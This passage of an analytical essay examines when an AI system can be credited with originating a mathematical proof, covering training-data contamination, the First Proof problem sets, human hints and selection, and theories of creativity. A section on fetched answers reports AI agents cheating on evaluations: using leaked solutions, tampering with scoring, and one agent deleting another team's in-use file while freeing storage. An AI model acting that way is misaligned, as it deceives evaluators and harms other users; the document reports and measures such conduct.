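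The researchers thought problem 1089 was a very likely example. It asks how many points one needs in a space of many dimensions to guarantee a given number of different distances. The answer is in a remark in a 1981 paper, which was apparently written without knowledge that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opened that paper, but it mentioned the sequel many times, and the two papers have almost the same bibliographic details. The evidence for problem 659 is more mixed. A 2014 blog post contains nearly the same construction as Aletheia's but leaves out one of the cases that the problem requires, so Aletheia must have got that part from somewhere else or worked it out.

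The solution to Problem 1051 is the best candidate for one that was absent from the training data. The problem asks whether a certain infinite sum, built from a very fast-growing sequence of whole numbers, must be irrational. Feng and colleagues found earlier work on closely related problems, but nothing that settled this one and no human argument that had obviously inspired the proof. But the proof uses a classical idea and a known criterion for irrationality, so the solution counts as absent only if a shared method isn't treated as a match.

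### First Proof

With an old problem, people have to search everywhere a solution might have appeared. It is easier to start from a solution that nobody has published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions that had come up in their own research, in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, and the answers had never appeared on the internet, in a talk or in any public forum. They posted the questions with encrypted answers, which they made readable on 13 February.

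The questions were not completely secret, because the mathematicians had tested about 20 on commercial models before choosing ten. They did this partly to drop any question that already had an answer they didn't know about. They turned off the setting that lets companies train on conversations, but Google kept the chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30.

In the organisers' own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think gave essentially correct answers to two of the ten questions. Companies with stronger systems did better. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts judged about five answers from an internal OpenAI model correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. OpenAI acknowledges in *first proof submissions* that its controls were loose, since people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems.

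The authors also looked for the sources of the answers, and found several even though no finished proof had been public:

- On question 1, about a random field from quantum physics, Martin Hairer had once put a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro cited this note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof.
- On question 5, in algebraic topology, the models' proofs followed the outline of an earlier paper. So did the human proof.
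- Question 9 was a fourth-order version of a third-order theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published in 2024. A model that found that paper would have had what he called a "warm-start". Its proof nevertheless differed from his.
- On question 10, a model gave a faster method than Tamara Kolda's own, using an insight she had missed. She searched for a few technical terms and found the main idea in an existing paper.

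Question 10 is hard to classify under this definition. No text on the internet answered Kolda's question, so in one sense the solution was absent from the training data. But the solution's best idea had already been published, and Kolda might never have known that if she hadn't thought to search for it.

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers tightened the rules. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors tested candidate problems only through a service that kept no data. They dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models in these trials solved none of the ten remaining problems. The organisers then ran four AI systems on machines they controlled, with no human help, and expert referees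 graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the best system's score at six or seven.

Problem 2 tested almost exactly the difference between copying a solution and translating one. Richard Schwartz, who wrote it, had recently proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half-twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. That question had been open for almost 50 years. In Problem 2, he asked for the same number in a setting that allows certain kinds of stretching, so a solver could not simply quote his theorem and would have to either find its own proof or understand his and translate it to the new setting.

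Three of the four systems solved problem 2, and all three translated his work. One followed his paper line by line in places and used his terminology, even his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who had submitted this would have been accused of plagiarism. Yet the second half of the same answer contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. The systems could fetch some papers while they worked, so it is unclear whether the borrowed half came from the weights or from the internet.

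By contrast, one system proved the result in Problem 5, about a differential equation with random noise, with a proof that differed from the human one and reached a stronger intermediate conclusion. All three referees rated the system's proof essentially flawless. Both proofs used the same published lemma but applied it differently.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics". The contributors' proofs were new in the sense that they had been kept secret and nobody had posted them, but secrecy can't guarantee that the published literature contains nothing similar. For problem 2, the literature contained most of the argument.

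The third round, in October 2026, again used unpublished problems, a single attempt at each and anonymous grading (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), but the results were much better. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, a system from a mainly academic team that calls several commercial models many times, answered nine of the ten problems correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven, and at least one system solved each problem. But the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that both systems had web search switched on. The scores are strong evidence that AI can now prove unpublished results. They are less informative about where the arguments came from, because a proof with poor citations doesn't show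 which published work it used.

### Nobody can prove absence from data they can't see

The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Because Olmo 3's data is public, Spiesberger and colleagues were able to discover that one of its training sets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo developers then fixed the mistake.

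Searching the literature can only partly substitute for checking the training data, which may contain material that was never published. Liu notes that after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

Defenders can reply that they need good evidence, not proof, and that the timing of a result can provide it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from August 2025. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI chose a recent paper about gradient descent, a procedure that looks for a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper is about how long the steps can be while guaranteeing that the improvement never grows from one step to the next. Its first version proved that this holds for steps of up to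 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. A later version raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible.

Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked for an improvement. It proved a limit of 1.5/L. He argued that the paper was too recent to be in the training data and that nobody had asked the question before. He also read the record of the model's reasoning to make sure that it had not searched the web, and saw that its proof was quite different from the one in the later version. Each check covers a different way in which the answer could have leaked. (Researchers can go further by training models only on text from before a chosen date.)

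The reply works well for copies and paraphrases of a specific result, which can't be older than the result, but less well for general theorems and for the same argument in another setting, which may have been published decades earlier.

### Presence does not show use

A model can work out a solution afresh even if the solution was in its training data, because training on a text doesn't guarantee that the model retains it. Similarly, a student who solves a problem herself deserves credit even if an unread book on her shelf contains the answer. Olmo 3's training data contained a semantic duplicate of every MBPP exercise, yet when Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model further on exact copies of half of the exercises, its accuracy on that half rose by 17 percentage points. The model must therefore have been failing at least 17% of those exercises before, despite having trained on material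 that should have been enough to solve them.

Defenders can say that we usually can't tell whether a model used a solution that was in its training data, so it is safer to withhold credit. Schools follow a similar rule when they cancel an exam after a leak without finding out which pupils saw the questions. This is a sensible policy for tests, and First Proof was right to drop questions with known answers. But cancelling an exam doesn't mean that no pupil could have solved the questions. The rule helps us decide when to trust a claim that a model solved something itself, but it doesn't define what that claim means. To find out whether a model used a solution in its training data, we would have to retrain it without that text or trace the text's influence on the answer.

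If this is right, absence from the training data isn't necessary for originating a solution. It is only a way of ruling out recall.

### A near neighbour may be enough

The training data may also lack the exact solution but contain something very close to it. The answers to Schwartz's problem are the clearest example. His new proof was secret, so the three systems that solved the problem meet the definition if it rules out only copies and paraphrases. But for half of the problem, they mostly reworked an argument that had taken him about four years, on and off, to find.

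Training on duplicates of some benchmark questions can help a model answer others that have no duplicate in the data. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on text that was merely similar in embedding barely changed accuracy. The model also hardly improved on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but its accuracy there was close to chance, so this result is weak evidence. The model had apparently learned how MuSR's type of question works, which a check for overlap with each question would have missed.

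The natural reply is to count more things as matches. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of a semantic duplicate gives defenders a principled limit, under which a neighbour counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the problem. In the small example, the page about n² + n would probably not count, since it doesn't cover multiples of 3, whereas the puzzle about remainders would.

But whether a neighbour is enough depends on who is using it. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, and thought that a student without it might work for years. A weaker student might have got nowhere even with the earlier proof. A strong enough solver could prove a great many theorems from the axioms of arithmetic alone, and on this definition would get no credit for any of them. So what counts as a match depends not only on the training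 data but also on how much work we allow between a neighbour and the solution, and for which solver.

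## The view that the model must have had no hints or partial solutions

A teacher who asks whether a pupil solved a problem herself wants to know whether anybody helped her, not whether she had read about a similar one. If we judge models the same way, a model may use everything it learned in training, however close that comes to the solution, and only help with this particular problem counts against it.

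Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from the fourth century BC, contains an early example of how hard it can be to judge such help. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has had no lessons in geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. He checks beforehand only that the boy speaks Greek. The boy suggests four feet, but when Socrates draws that square, the boy sees that its area is sixteen square feet, not eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. After a few more questions, the boy has agreed that each diagonal cuts a small square in half. The tilted square's area is therefore eight square feet, half that of the big square, and its side is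 the diagonal of the original square.

Socrates says that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions, and concludes that the boy had the answer in him all along. Critics object that Socrates drew the diagonals and that the boy mostly had to say yes. Defenders reply that the boy gave up his wrong answers because he worked out the areas, and that he had to see for himself why the diagonals halve the squares. Both sides seem to be right about different things. The boy may well have understood the proof, but the idea of drawing the diagonals, which makes the proof work, came from Socrates.

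Neither side thinks the boy's Greek or his ability to count disqualifies him. In the dilemma's terms, the baseline B is the problem statement plus everything the solver had learned before it met the problem. A *hint* is any further information at run time that makes the solution easier to find. A *partial solution* is a hint that is itself a step of the solution, such as an outline or a lemma (an intermediate result). On this definition, a model originated a solution if it had neither. People often call such a result *autonomous*, which means that nobody added mathematical or technical input after posing the problem.

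The definition is much easier to apply than one that depends on secret training data, because a log of the prompts and tool calls shows what reached the model. Test organisers can also prevent help. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the third round of First Proof gave each system 24 hours for all ten problems and allowed no human help during that time.

### From choosing a problem to giving an outline

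The table lists eight kinds of help, roughly from weakest to strongest, with an example of each for the problem of doubling the square.

| Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Asking how to double a square |
| Clarifying the statement | Explaining that the area should double, not the side |
| Encouragement | Telling the boy that he will get there if he keeps trying |
| Saying that an answer exists, or which way it goes | Saying that the side is longer than two feet and shorter than four |
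| Rejecting wrong attempts | Showing that four feet and three feet are both wrong |
| Naming a technique | Suggesting that he cut up the squares with slanting lines |
| Giving a lemma | Pointing out that a diagonal cuts a square in half |
| Giving an outline | Drawing the tilted square and asking for its area |

The ranking is rough, because a detailed version of a weak kind of help can give away more than a vague version of a strong one. Even the problem statement can give away part of the solution, though anyone who works on a set problem has to be told what it is. If Socrates had asked the boy to show that the square on the diagonal has twice the area of the original, the boy would have been given the diagonal and would only have had to check it.

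Telling a system what Erdős meant by an ambiguous question gives it none of the proof, but can determine whether it works on the intended problem. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia tended to choose the easiest reading of an ambiguous question, even where an expert would see that nobody could have meant it.

Rewording a problem can even supply a technique. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses language models to improve a computer program over many rounds of variation and selection. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and code that scores each new version. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier work with the system, the kissing-number problem, which asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without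 overlapping. Specialists found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a search program with a time limit than when they asked directly for an arrangement of balls. They had the system improve the starting arrangement and the search method together. By rewording the request, the specialists had told the system how to go about solving the problem.

Price's prompt for Erdős problem 1196 contained several weak kinds of help. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he gave the model the problem statement "without other information". The prompt posted in pr337h4m's thread contains slightly more. It calls the task a test, which suggests that somebody already knows the answer, and it names the subject as "number theory and primitive sets" (the technical name for the sets in the problem). But it asks for a "proof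 or disproof", so it doesn't reveal whether the statement is true. None of this is a step of the proof, and it would be harsh to say that Price helped with the mathematics. People also used encouraging prompts in the 2026 work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

### Measuring a hint in bits

We can compare different kinds of help by how much each one raises the chance of success. If a solver succeeds at a rate p₀ without a hint and p₁ with it, we can say that the hint is worth

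value in bits = log₂(p₁ / p₀)

so that each bit doubles the success rate. This is only an illustration, not a standard that mathematicians or AI developers use.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, but in 1 of every 4 when told the right technique. The hint raises the success rate 250-fold, so it provides log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to certainty takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so about 2 bits of difficulty remain. If a lemma then raises the rate to 1 in 2, it adds another bit, for a total of about 9. A misleading hint lowers the success rate, so its value in bits is negative.

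The same hint can help some solvers more than others. For example, a model might disprove a false conjecture in one of every ten attempts to do so. If it already tries to disprove the conjecture half of the time, it gains 1 bit from learning that the conjecture is false. If it tries to disprove it only once in 100 attempts, because it nearly always looks for a proof, it gains between 6 and 7 bits. When an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, the MAA gave it credit for being willing to suppose that he was wrong. The model would have deserved less of that credit if somebody had told it that he was wrong, although the construction would still have been its own.

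A strong solver gains little from any hint. If a model already solves a problem half of the time, even a complete proof is worth only 1 bit to it, because the measure shows how much easier the problem became, not how much of the solution somebody gave away.

Another example of the difference is the false encouragement Barreto and Price gave GPT-5.2 Pro when they made problem 728 sound easier than it was. If it raised the model's success rate, it was worth some bits. But it contained no mathematics, and a pupil usually keeps the credit for a proof even if her teacher told her not to give up. A sensible version of the definition would therefore count only information about the solution and treat encouragement as part of the conditions under which the model worked. People still disagree about whether Barreto and Price's request for a different approach to problem 728 was the kind of help that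 counts.

The measure is also hard to use. It is undefined if the solver never succeeds without the hint, and distinguishing a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes thousands of attempts. Few people could run that many on a research problem.

### Choosing among many attempts

People can also help after a model has finished. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, one of them is right, and a mathematician finds it. A random pick would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so her choice supplied about 10 bits of information. That is more than the 8 bits for naming the technique, even though she told the model nothing. Ten bits is the most she could have supplied by choosing among 1,000 attempts. She would have supplied fewer bits if ten of the attempts had been right, or if the model had already marked the promising ones.

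People often select the useful outputs from AI systems. In the study of 700 Erdős problems, people picked out 13 useful answers from 200, so their grading supplied about 4 bits of information. In another project, people gave several models the same prompt about independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no direct connections between them. Feng and colleagues report that the mathematicians found only Aletheia's output useful.

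It isn't obvious that selection by a person should reduce the model's credit, since the proof was complete before anybody chose it. But a person who finds a proof in random typing has done all the work. Counting the bits of selection helps show how far a real model is from random typing. A proof of 1,000 characters on a keyboard with 30 keys is one of 30¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so singling it out takes about 4,900 bits, or fewer given that there are many ways to write a proof. If the mathematician supplied 10 of these bits, the model supplied nearly all the rest, though many of them just by writing grammatical sentences.

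So selection does little to change who wrote the proof, but it affects what we can conclude about the model. A model may find a proof once in 1,000 attempts and be unable to identify which attempt is correct. Jiang and colleagues give a related warning about OpenAI's October 2026 mathematical results. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, then selected and combined outputs for a catalogue of 372 families of results, so neither number measures how often the model succeeds.

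A computer can often do the selecting. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each model had one run at each problem, in which it could keep trying until it succeeded, had spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours. It had no network access and nobody guided it. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other models scored zero.

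Counting every rejection of a wrong attempt as help seems too strict, because it would mean that Lean helped Astra whenever it rejected a faulty proof. Lean applies the same rules of logic to every problem and contains no information about how to solve this one. Such a checker can reasonably count as part of the solver, as long as the credit goes to the whole system, "Astra with Lean", and no person chooses among the results. An answer key is different because it contains the answer to the problem. AlphaEvolve's evaluation function falls between Lean and an answer key, since a computer applies it but somebody has to write it for each problem.

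Large systems make it even harder to say what counts as part of the solver. In September 2026, OpenAI released a manuscript and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after around 10,000 AI agents had worked on it at the same time. Jiang and colleagues report that the agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Many of those messages were presumably hints if the solver is a single agent, but they were part of the solver's own reasoning if the solver is the whole system.

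### How people record the help

Applying this definition to a published result requires knowing what help the model had, and that information is often unpublished. Tao complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding and the computing cost frequently go undisclosed. Adamczewski and Bloom add that many of the users are probably sophisticated mathematicians, whose insight may have steered the search.

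In January 2026, Tao sorted the AI-assisted solutions to Erdős problems into four rough grades. In the first, AI systems found short proofs completely by themselves, mostly with standard techniques. In the second, they improved existing solutions, for instance by turning a partial solution into a full one. In the third, they supplied crucial calculations or proofs of key steps in more complex collaborations with people. In the fourth, people wrote difficult papers by mostly traditional means and used AI for secondary tasks such as code and references. Tao observed that the solutions with the most AI involvement at the time tended to be the least difficult or novel. AI has since solved several problems that Adamczewski and Bloom describe as famous in their fields, including the one about distances in the plane.

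Feng and colleagues proposed a more formal scheme in February 2026, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It has three levels of autonomy:

| Level | Who did the mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core content and the AI's part was minor | A paper on decision processes in which Aletheia improved one ingredient |
| C, collaboration | People and AI both contributed something essential | A paper on independent sets in which Aletheia gave an outline and people completed the proof |
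| A, essentially autonomous | AI produced the core content without essential human intervention | A paper that calculates certain constants in geometry, called eigenweights |

A separate scale rates the mathematical significance of the result from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. Feng and colleagues rated the eigenweights paper A2, meaning it was autonomous and good enough for a research journal. They rated their solution to Erdős problem 1051 A1, and four other Erdős solutions A0. None of their results reached level 3. Separate scales are useful because a model can do something trivial without help.

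The levels describe a whole paper, but people may want to know who originated a particular argument in it. For the paper on decision processes, a number theorist had already proved a bound that was good enough for the purpose. Aletheia then devised an independent argument that gave a better bound than any from people or other systems. The paper is still at level H because the AI contributed a small part, which Feng and colleagues think the human authors could have supplied themselves. Even if they could have, that would not show that somebody helped Aletheia.

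Feng and colleagues published "Human-AI Interaction Cards", which list the main exchanges in order and link to the original prompts and outputs. The card for eigenweights has three exchanges. A person asked for the constants for one type of mathematical group, and Aletheia gave a fully correct solution. The person then asked about two further types, and Aletheia solved those with variants of the same tools. People only posed the questions, so this counts as level A. However, splitting a problem into cases and choosing which to try first can be a mild hint, and the card at least shows that someone did this.

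In the card for independent sets, it was Aletheia that helped two mathematicians. It supplied an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas, and they worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs. By the definition in this section, the mathematicians did not originate the result, because they had an outline, but they did originate some of its proofs. A single verdict on the whole solution hides this, so it is better to apply the definition to each step.

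Other proposals favour a detailed record over a single label. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) recommend that papers disclose what AI contributed to formulating the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and explaining it to human readers. Jiang and colleagues want a history of interventions that includes who supplied references and who chose between approaches. These records would be more informative than the word "autonomous", but only if people keep them while they work.

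The largest collection of such judgments is probably a wiki that Tao set up on AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It divides entries by whether humans were significantly involved and, where they weren't, by what people knew of the literature. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries in September 2026, after updates to the wiki had stopped, and its latest data were from 30 June.

| Category | What it covers | Problems | Entries |
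|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human involvement, and no comparable literature found | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | No significant human involvement, but people found comparable literature afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | No significant human involvement, but people already knew of comparable literature | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement, with or without comparable literature | 116 | 132 |
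| Literature search | AI-assisted searches for earlier work | 77 | 84 |
| Formalization | Versions of a result or proof that a computer can check | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | Help with wording or exposition | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | Help with calculations | 3 | 3 |

These numbers are not a count of problems solved, because a problem can appear in several categories and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success, and it sets no threshold for "significant" involvement.

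The categories are still useful because they separate help from novelty. If nobody gave the model a hint, a correct proof "alongside literature" satisfies the definition in this section just as a standalone one does, even though somebody had already published something comparable. For a proof "building on literature", we would need to know whether the model received that literature in the prompt, found it with a tool or learned it in training.

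### Answers that the model fetches

A model with tools can find the answer on the web, in a code repository or among the files of the test it is taking. This is help even if nobody offered it, since a pupil who copies the answer from her teacher's desk has had more help than one who was given a small hint. The definition of help should therefore cover any information about the solution that reaches the model at run time, whether somebody gave it or the model took it. Otherwise, a model that looked up the answer would count as having solved the problem by itself.

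The US standards agency NIST calls one form of this *solution contamination*, in which an agent solves a test task using information that the testers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. One of NIST's examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems. Such cases generally arise when testers leave the answer, or something that reveals it, where the model can find it.

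Evaluators usually report fetched answers together with other kinds of cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It did not prompt any model specifically to cheat. Another language model reads the full record of the tested model's reasoning and actions and flags suspicious cases. Because this monitor can miss cases, UK AISI treats its results as lower bounds on cheating.

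In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%.

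These rates include tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected, as well as fetching answers. In one example from Faisal, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That was cheating, but nobody had helped the agent find a solution. So the rates don't show how often a model obtained an answer it should have worked out. But the range is wide enough that a claim of unaided work needs a check of the logs, at least for the models with the highest rates.

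Not everything a model looks up is a hint or partial solution. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier. A human mathematician would expect to have a library, and no paper was likely to contain a complete solution because the problems were open. But a paper could still contain the decisive lemma, and someone would then have to judge whether the model had consulted a general reference or found a partial solution. This is much like deciding what counts as a match in the training data.

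### A solution stored in the weights

The main objection to this definition is that a model can satisfy it by reciting a solution from memory. For example, a remark in a 1981 paper had answered Erdős problem 1089. Suppose one model opens the paper and copies the remark, while another learned the paper in training and writes out the same remark from memory. Only the second model meets the definition, although neither worked out the answer. Feng and colleagues call the second case "subconscious plagiarism".

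Defenders can point out that a closed-book exam also lets a student write down a proof she has memorised, and the examiners accept it as her own work. But they accept it because they want to find out what she knows. They wouldn't say that she had discovered the theorem, and someone who says that a model solved an open problem is claiming that the model discovered something.

The gap also gives developers an easy way to turn a failure into a success. If a model needs to look up a certain paper to solve a problem, they can train the next version on that paper and switch off web search. The new version may then write the same proof without help at run time. On this definition, the new version originated the solution and the earlier one did not, even though the only difference is that the new version got the paper during training instead of at run time.

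One fix is to combine the two definitions and require both that the model had no help at run time and that its training data did not contain the solution. The wiki's "AI standalone" category roughly follows this approach, but with a search of the literature instead of the training data. The combined definition would exclude the remembered remark, but it brings back all the difficulties of deciding what counts as the same solution. It would also give a model full credit for applying a well-known method in a routine way to a problem nobody had bothered to try, and some mathematicians think solving a problem oneself takes more than that.

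## The dispute over whether recombining known ideas is enough

A model can write a proof without help that was not in its training data, and still use only methods that mathematicians already knew. Some people hold that such a proof belongs to those who devised the methods, because the model only assembled their work. Others reply that solving a problem consists of finding the right methods and fitting them together, and that most mathematicians do little else.

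Both sides let a solver use known ideas but disagree about what it must add. The strict version of this baseline requires at least one new component in the solution, such as a new kind of object or a new method of proof. The lenient version also accepts a *recombination*, a solution made entirely of known ideas that nobody had put together in that way, because the combination can itself count as the new idea.

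The strict version reflects the value mathematicians place on new methods. One good method can lead to dozens of theorems, and mathematicians often admire the person who found it more than the people who applied it later. But if the inventors of a method had it for decades without solving a problem, something was still missing, and whoever supplied it has a claim to the solution.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

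Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity, which help to show what the two sides disagree about.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. For example, in any row of n whole numbers, some run of neighbouring numbers (possibly a single number) adds up to a multiple of n. This is because the row has n + 1 running totals, counting the 0 at the start, but division by n leaves only n possible remainders, so two of the totals must leave the same one. Their difference is then a multiple of n, and it is also the sum of the numbers added between them. With 4, 7 and 5, the totals are 0, 4, 11 and 16. Both 4 and 16 leave remainder 1 on division by 3, so 7 + 5 must be a multiple of 3. Finding the proof means seeing that three pieces of school mathematics belong together: running totals, remainders, and the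 fact that n + 1 things can't all go in different boxes if there are only n boxes.

Exploratory creativity means finding out what an accepted framework allows. The ancient Greeks could draw regular polygons with 3, 5 and 15 sides using only a ruler and compass. In 1796 the eighteen-year-old Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that the same rules also allow one with 17 sides, which nobody had noticed in two thousand years.

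Transformational creativity changes the framework, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. In Euclid's geometry, if a point is not on a line, exactly one line through that point is parallel to the first. In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each worked out a geometry in which many parallel lines pass through the point.

The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. Gauss found his polygon by turning a question about drawing into one about equations, so his discovery was arguably a combination as well. This matters when researchers try to sort solutions into such classes.

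Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who taught himself mathematics in India largely from one outdated book, rediscovered many results that Europeans already knew. Those results were new to him but not to history, whereas Gauss's polygon was new to both.

We would normally say that Ramanujan solved those problems himself, so a baseline that requires an idea new to history is stricter than the standard we apply to people. Such an idea can't have been in the training data, so the model can't have recalled it. But neither being new to history nor being absent from the training data is part of what it means to solve a problem yourself.

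### Tao's clever student

In January 2026, Tao compared the system that solved Erdős problem 728 to a clever student and added that it had so much background knowledge that "it can fake actual understanding", The Star reports. He also suggested that nobody had properly dealt with the problem before because mathematicians had only agreed on what it meant in the previous month or so. A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard or because few people have seriously tried it, and a routine method may be enough to solve the second kind.

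The comparison supports the strict view less than it seems to. A student who has memorised everything for a test knows the methods of the course, but not the answers to this year's questions. To answer a question that isn't in her notes, she has to choose a method and adapt it. The comparison does suggest that she wouldn't know how to answer a question that needed a method from outside the course.

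By May 2026 Tao had commented differently on another proof, an AI model's solution to Erdős problem 1196. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, wrote that AI systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature, but that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in cases such as this one. People who had worked on the problem had begun by translating it into the language of probability. The model kept to the language of whole numbers, but Tao said that its solution implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Tao's two comments concern different problems, so the second doesn't withdraw the first, but it does credit a model with making a connection, which is creativity of Boden's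 combinational kind.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Castelvecchi that the result on problem 1196 was "reasonably interesting", unlike the other recent AI solutions to Erdős problems. He was also puzzled that models weren't already making big discoveries, since they knew more mathematics than any person, reasoned well and never got tired. The lack of big discoveries is hard to explain if recombining ideas is easy once you know enough, because systems that had read nearly everything should then have been solving major problems well before 2026.

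### The case for requiring new concepts

AI systems resolved several famous conjectures later that year, but Aschieri argues in *What Is Creativity?* that even these results lacked an important kind of creativity. He distinguishes analytic intelligence, which solves problems with ideas already in the premises, the desired conclusion or established techniques, from synthetic intelligence, which creates general concepts worth having in their own right. He thinks AI models now have plenty of analytic intelligence but have yet to show the synthetic kind. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, for instance, linked geometry with algebraic number theory, but mathematicians already knew of that link.

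His example of synthesis is the history of linear algebra. Leibniz and Cramer used grids of coefficients to solve systems of equations. In the nineteenth century Eisenstein, Cayley and Sylvester began to treat a grid as a single object, a matrix, that could be multiplied by another. In 1844 Hermann Grassmann published a version of linear algebra without coordinates, and in 1888 Giuseppe Peano turned it into the modern definition of a vector space. This took about two centuries, and for much of that time people were building definitions without a major problem to apply them to.

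Aschieri argues that reinforcement learning does little to encourage such work. If training rewards a model only for solving the problem, the model gets no reward for spending 10,000 steps on defining new concepts unless that work helps solve the problem. He also gives a good objection to his own argument. Students also train on ordinary problems and have their first deep insights when a doctorate gives them years to work on something, so models that run for weeks or months might develop the same ability. He expects the evidence to settle the matter by the end of 2027.

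Even if Aschieri is right about concepts, the models could still have solved the problems. He says that solving problems that have been open for decades "does require a degree of originality", because somebody has to adapt the known methods and combine them in a way no one had envisaged. He argues that models lack one kind of creativity, but that is not a reason to credit someone else with their proofs.

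A reader of the essay replied with a version of the parity argument, noting that even Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture relied on Richard Hamilton's earlier work. This is a fair reply to the most extreme form of the strict view. It is less effective against the form that requires one new component, because Perelman added powerful techniques of his own to Hamilton's. His proof also doesn't show how often ordinary research would meet that requirement.

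### Counting the combinations

A sceptic can say of any apparent recombination that somebody, somewhere in the training text, had already made it. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, answered this with a counting argument. The number of ways to choose k skills from a list of N is

C(N, k) = N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

With 1,000 skills taken five at a time, this is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

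No training text could cover every set of five skills, just as none could cover every pair of eight-digit numbers. If every 50-token passage of DeepSeek's training text showed a different set, the text would contain about 296 billion sets, less than 4% of the total. Real writing often repeats the same combinations, so the true share would be far lower. Most sets never occur in any collection of text, so a model that could only recall would fail on nearly every set drawn at random.

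We can make this more exact. Let f be the share of all sets that occur in the training data, and s the model's success rate on randomly drawn sets. Recall can explain success on at most a share f of the draws, so

share of successes on unseen sets ≥ (s − f) / s

If a model succeeds on 30% of random sets and its data contained 4% of them, at least about 87% of its successes involve sets it had never seen. A single success proves little, since that set might have been in the data, so the argument needs a success rate measured on randomly drawn sets.

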